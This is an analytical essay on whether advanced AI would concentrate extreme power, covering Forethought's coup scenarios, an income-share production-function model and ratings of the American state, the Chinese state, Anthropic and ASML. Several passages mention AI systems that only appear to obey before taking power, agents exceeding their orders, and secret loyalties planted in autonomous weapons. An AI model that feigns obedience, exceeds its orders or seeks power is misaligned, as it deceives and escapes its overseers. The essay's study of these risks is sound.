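*Extreme power concentration*, a research overview on the forum LessWrong, begins by assuming that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its operators want. The claim that power comes down to directing the most capable systems depends on the same assumption. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes that anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI to hand over power afterwards, and can't easily use people to keep it in check.

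Forethought says its warning about coups doesn't depend on the systems being aligned. Plotters might carry out a successful coup with systems that only appeared to obey, and the systems might then take power for themselves. That is a good reason to worry about coups, but the person giving the orders would never have had the power that the thesis assigns to them. AI agents exceeded their orders in 2026, which suggests that developers can't yet assume that their systems will obey.

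Even a reliable system needs a rule about whose orders to follow. Forethought imagines robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on what to do when the two conflict. It recommends training AI to follow the law, buying military systems from several developers, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of them to stage a coup. If a government adopted those rules early and enforced them, the head of state could not direct the army at will, however capable the army's AI was.

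### What happens to the owners of everything else

According to Stead and Hobbs, ordinary people have in the past bargained with their labour, buying power, role in armies and cooperation with government. If the thesis is right, all of these will lose their value. The scarcity objection is that when one input becomes abundant, whatever is still needed alongside it becomes more valuable.

A production function with two inputs shows when this happens:

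output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

A is the amount of AI and B is an input that doesn't grow, such as land, energy or human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output,

AI's share of income = A^ρ / (A^ρ + B^ρ)

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and AI then grows ninefold. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so AI's share is (1/9) / (1/9 + 1), or 10 per cent. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, so AI's share is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. The table sets output at 100 before AI grows.

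| Case | Output | Income of AI's owners | Income of the other owners | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 180 | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| After, σ = 2 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

The owners of the fixed input get richer in both cases. In the first, AI's owners get poorer even though they have nine times as much to sell. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell compares such owners to people who own the oases in a desert. If they dig so many wells that the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that they earn less despite selling more.

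In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share of income falls to zero if machines eventually do every task, but capital's share falls to zero if people always do some tasks.

It is hard to say which case is closer for land, energy and materials. Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, with few signs of a rise. He expects their share to reach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the available land, but thinks that may be a long way off. Energy is already scarce near some data centres, but new power lines can end local shortages.

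Economists also disagree about future demand for human work. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people may keep paying for human involvement. In one of his experiments, buyers valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. Trammell replied in the same conversation that a Mongolian in the distant past might have expected machines to satisfy everyone's demand for horses, yogurt and tents, leaving people to spend all their money on singers. Instead, machines produced new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas says economists lack the data on demand that would settle the question.

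An AI company can also buy the scarce input. If it owns its power plants and land, it collects both incomes in the table, and the sellers lose their bargaining power. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) therefore treats ownership as a separate question from scarcity. It also finds that a fixed stock of compute earns high rents only while demand stays high relative to capacity.

### Why a share of income is a poor measure of power

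*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) uses AI's share of income, in a similar production function, to measure how far power has shifted to AI. This confuses the value of one more unit of AI with the value of the whole supply. If σ is 0.5, AI earns only 10 per cent of income, but output falls to zero without it. A company that owned all the AI could therefore stop the economy, as could the owner of the other input.

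If σ is 2, the two sides no longer depend on each other equally. Without AI, the other owners could produce only 25 of the 400 units. AI's owners could produce 225 by themselves, so they have a much better fallback if talks fail. This matches the reduction thesis, except that under the thesis AI's owners would lose almost nothing by working alone.

Power also depends on how many owners there are and whether they can act together. Land might earn most of a country's income but belong to millions of people who don't act together. Dominating a market isn't enough either if buyers can go elsewhere. Trammell notes that two private firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, which gives them little political or military power, presumably because buyers can switch to other foods.

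### Seizing the machines

Owners keep their income only while someone protects their property. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* notes that revolutionaries seized the nobles' capital by force, and suggests that owners of capital could also lose it lawfully, through rules too complex for them to follow. AI companies seem vulnerable to both kinds of loss, because their data centres can't move and need outside electricity, and their executives live under some government's laws. In 2026 the American government showed that it could halt an AI company's best models within hours, but it did not show that it could make the company build what it wanted.

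Seizing an AI company by force yields less than seizing an oilfield, because the weights may be encrypted or stored elsewhere and the engineers may leave. But a government that only wants to stop the company from operating doesn't need the engineers' help.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that sufficiently capable systems could supply the force themselves. According to Forethought, a small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over an army's autonomous weapons, a developer could plant secret loyalties in them, or a company could build its own weapons. In one of its scenarios, a company replaces its staff with AI and raises trillions of dollars for robot factories. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders a swarm of tiny drones to attack key officials and declares himself acting head of state.

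Hacking weapons or planting loyalties in them works only after an army has come to rely on autonomous weapons. Building a private drone force takes factories, metals and energy, all of which would have to be somewhere a government could inspect or bomb. The force could succeed only if the drones obeyed and the government either failed to notice or lacked AI good enough to respond.

A secret weapons programme is more likely to stay hidden if it is finished quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering it. A programme that takes 24 months then has an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden, while one that takes three months has a 73 per cent chance. This is why Forethought puts so much weight on AI that could do years of weapons research in months. Faster research would help the plotters much less if factories still took two years to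 build.

The coercion objection is weaker against a head of state, who already commands soldiers and police. Trammell notes that a government with an obedient robot army could suppress a revolution without popular support. But a president who won an election and then signed procurement orders for such an army would have acquired it through the powers of the office. The thesis is more convincing about how such a ruler would keep power than about how anyone would first get it.

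Trammell also suggests that "real power" may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. People whose labour nobody wants might still be able to demand a say in government if enough of them could do serious damage. He thinks a society might find a safe way to arrange this. The ability to do damage seems a poor substitute for being needed, because a government that fears its citizens has a reason to watch and disarm them.

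### Four actors against the five tests

The table rates four actors on the assets that give each the most influence over AI. Anthropic represents frontier laboratories and ASML chokepoint suppliers. The ratings are judgements about late 2026.

| | American state | Chinese state | Anthropic | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main asset | Authority over American chips, clouds and developers | Authority over Chinese developers and refined minerals | Its best models and the staff who make them | EUV lithography machines |
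| Scarcity | High | High for minerals, low for models | High | High |
| Excludability | Medium | High for minerals, low for models | Medium | High |
| Convertibility | High | High at home, medium abroad | Medium | Low |
| Durability | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Command | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

For the American state, excludability is medium because the export controls restrict China's access to chips much better than they restrict what its models can do. China has only about a tenth of the compute supplied since 2022, which could support a high rating, but its models have trailed by only about seven months on average, which could support a low one. Command is also medium because Washington can stop American developers more easily than it can direct them.

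**Chinese state.** The state rates high on command because, as Segal argues, the Communist Party directs China's technology companies. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits that view. The Party's orders to these companies still seem to take effect, even though the companies have depended on rented machines abroad that another government can cut off. That dependence limits the computing power the Party can direct, not its authority over the companies, so it doesn't lower the rating. China rates low on excludability for models because most of its leading developers publish their weights. Its minerals are harder to replace, but only until other countries build refineries.

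*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that competitors, and eventually open models, will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, as they have matched earlier advances. The top position in Epoch AI's index changes often, which supports a low rating for the durability of Anthropic's lead. But Forethought expects leads to last longer once AI does most AI research. A laboratory could also already have a larger private lead than outsiders can measure.

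Anthropic's command is medium because, although its staff can change or withdraw its models, the company needs cloud suppliers to run them and the American government's tolerance to sell them. Convertibility is harder to rate because it depends on whom the laboratory is trying to influence. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that almost all the experts agreed that AI laboratories were already gaining power relative to the public sector. Segal adds that technology companies could cut a weaker state off from models or compute during a dispute over taxes. A small country might have to give in, but the American government would not.

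Nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, which could justify a higher rating for convertibility. But the machines bring the company money and influence with governments, and don't do any AI work for it. ASML rates low for command because, although it can refuse to service a machine, the Dutch government decides which countries may buy one, often under American pressure.

If the premises of the reduction thesis came true, Anthropic's ratings would change the most. Its convertibility would be high if its systems could build and operate weapons. Its durability would be high if AI research extended the company's lead faster than rivals could copy its advances. Its command would be high if it no longer needed human engineers or other companies' data centres. ASML's position would weaken if AI could design a replacement for its machines, though someone would still have to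 build the replacement and get it working in a factory.
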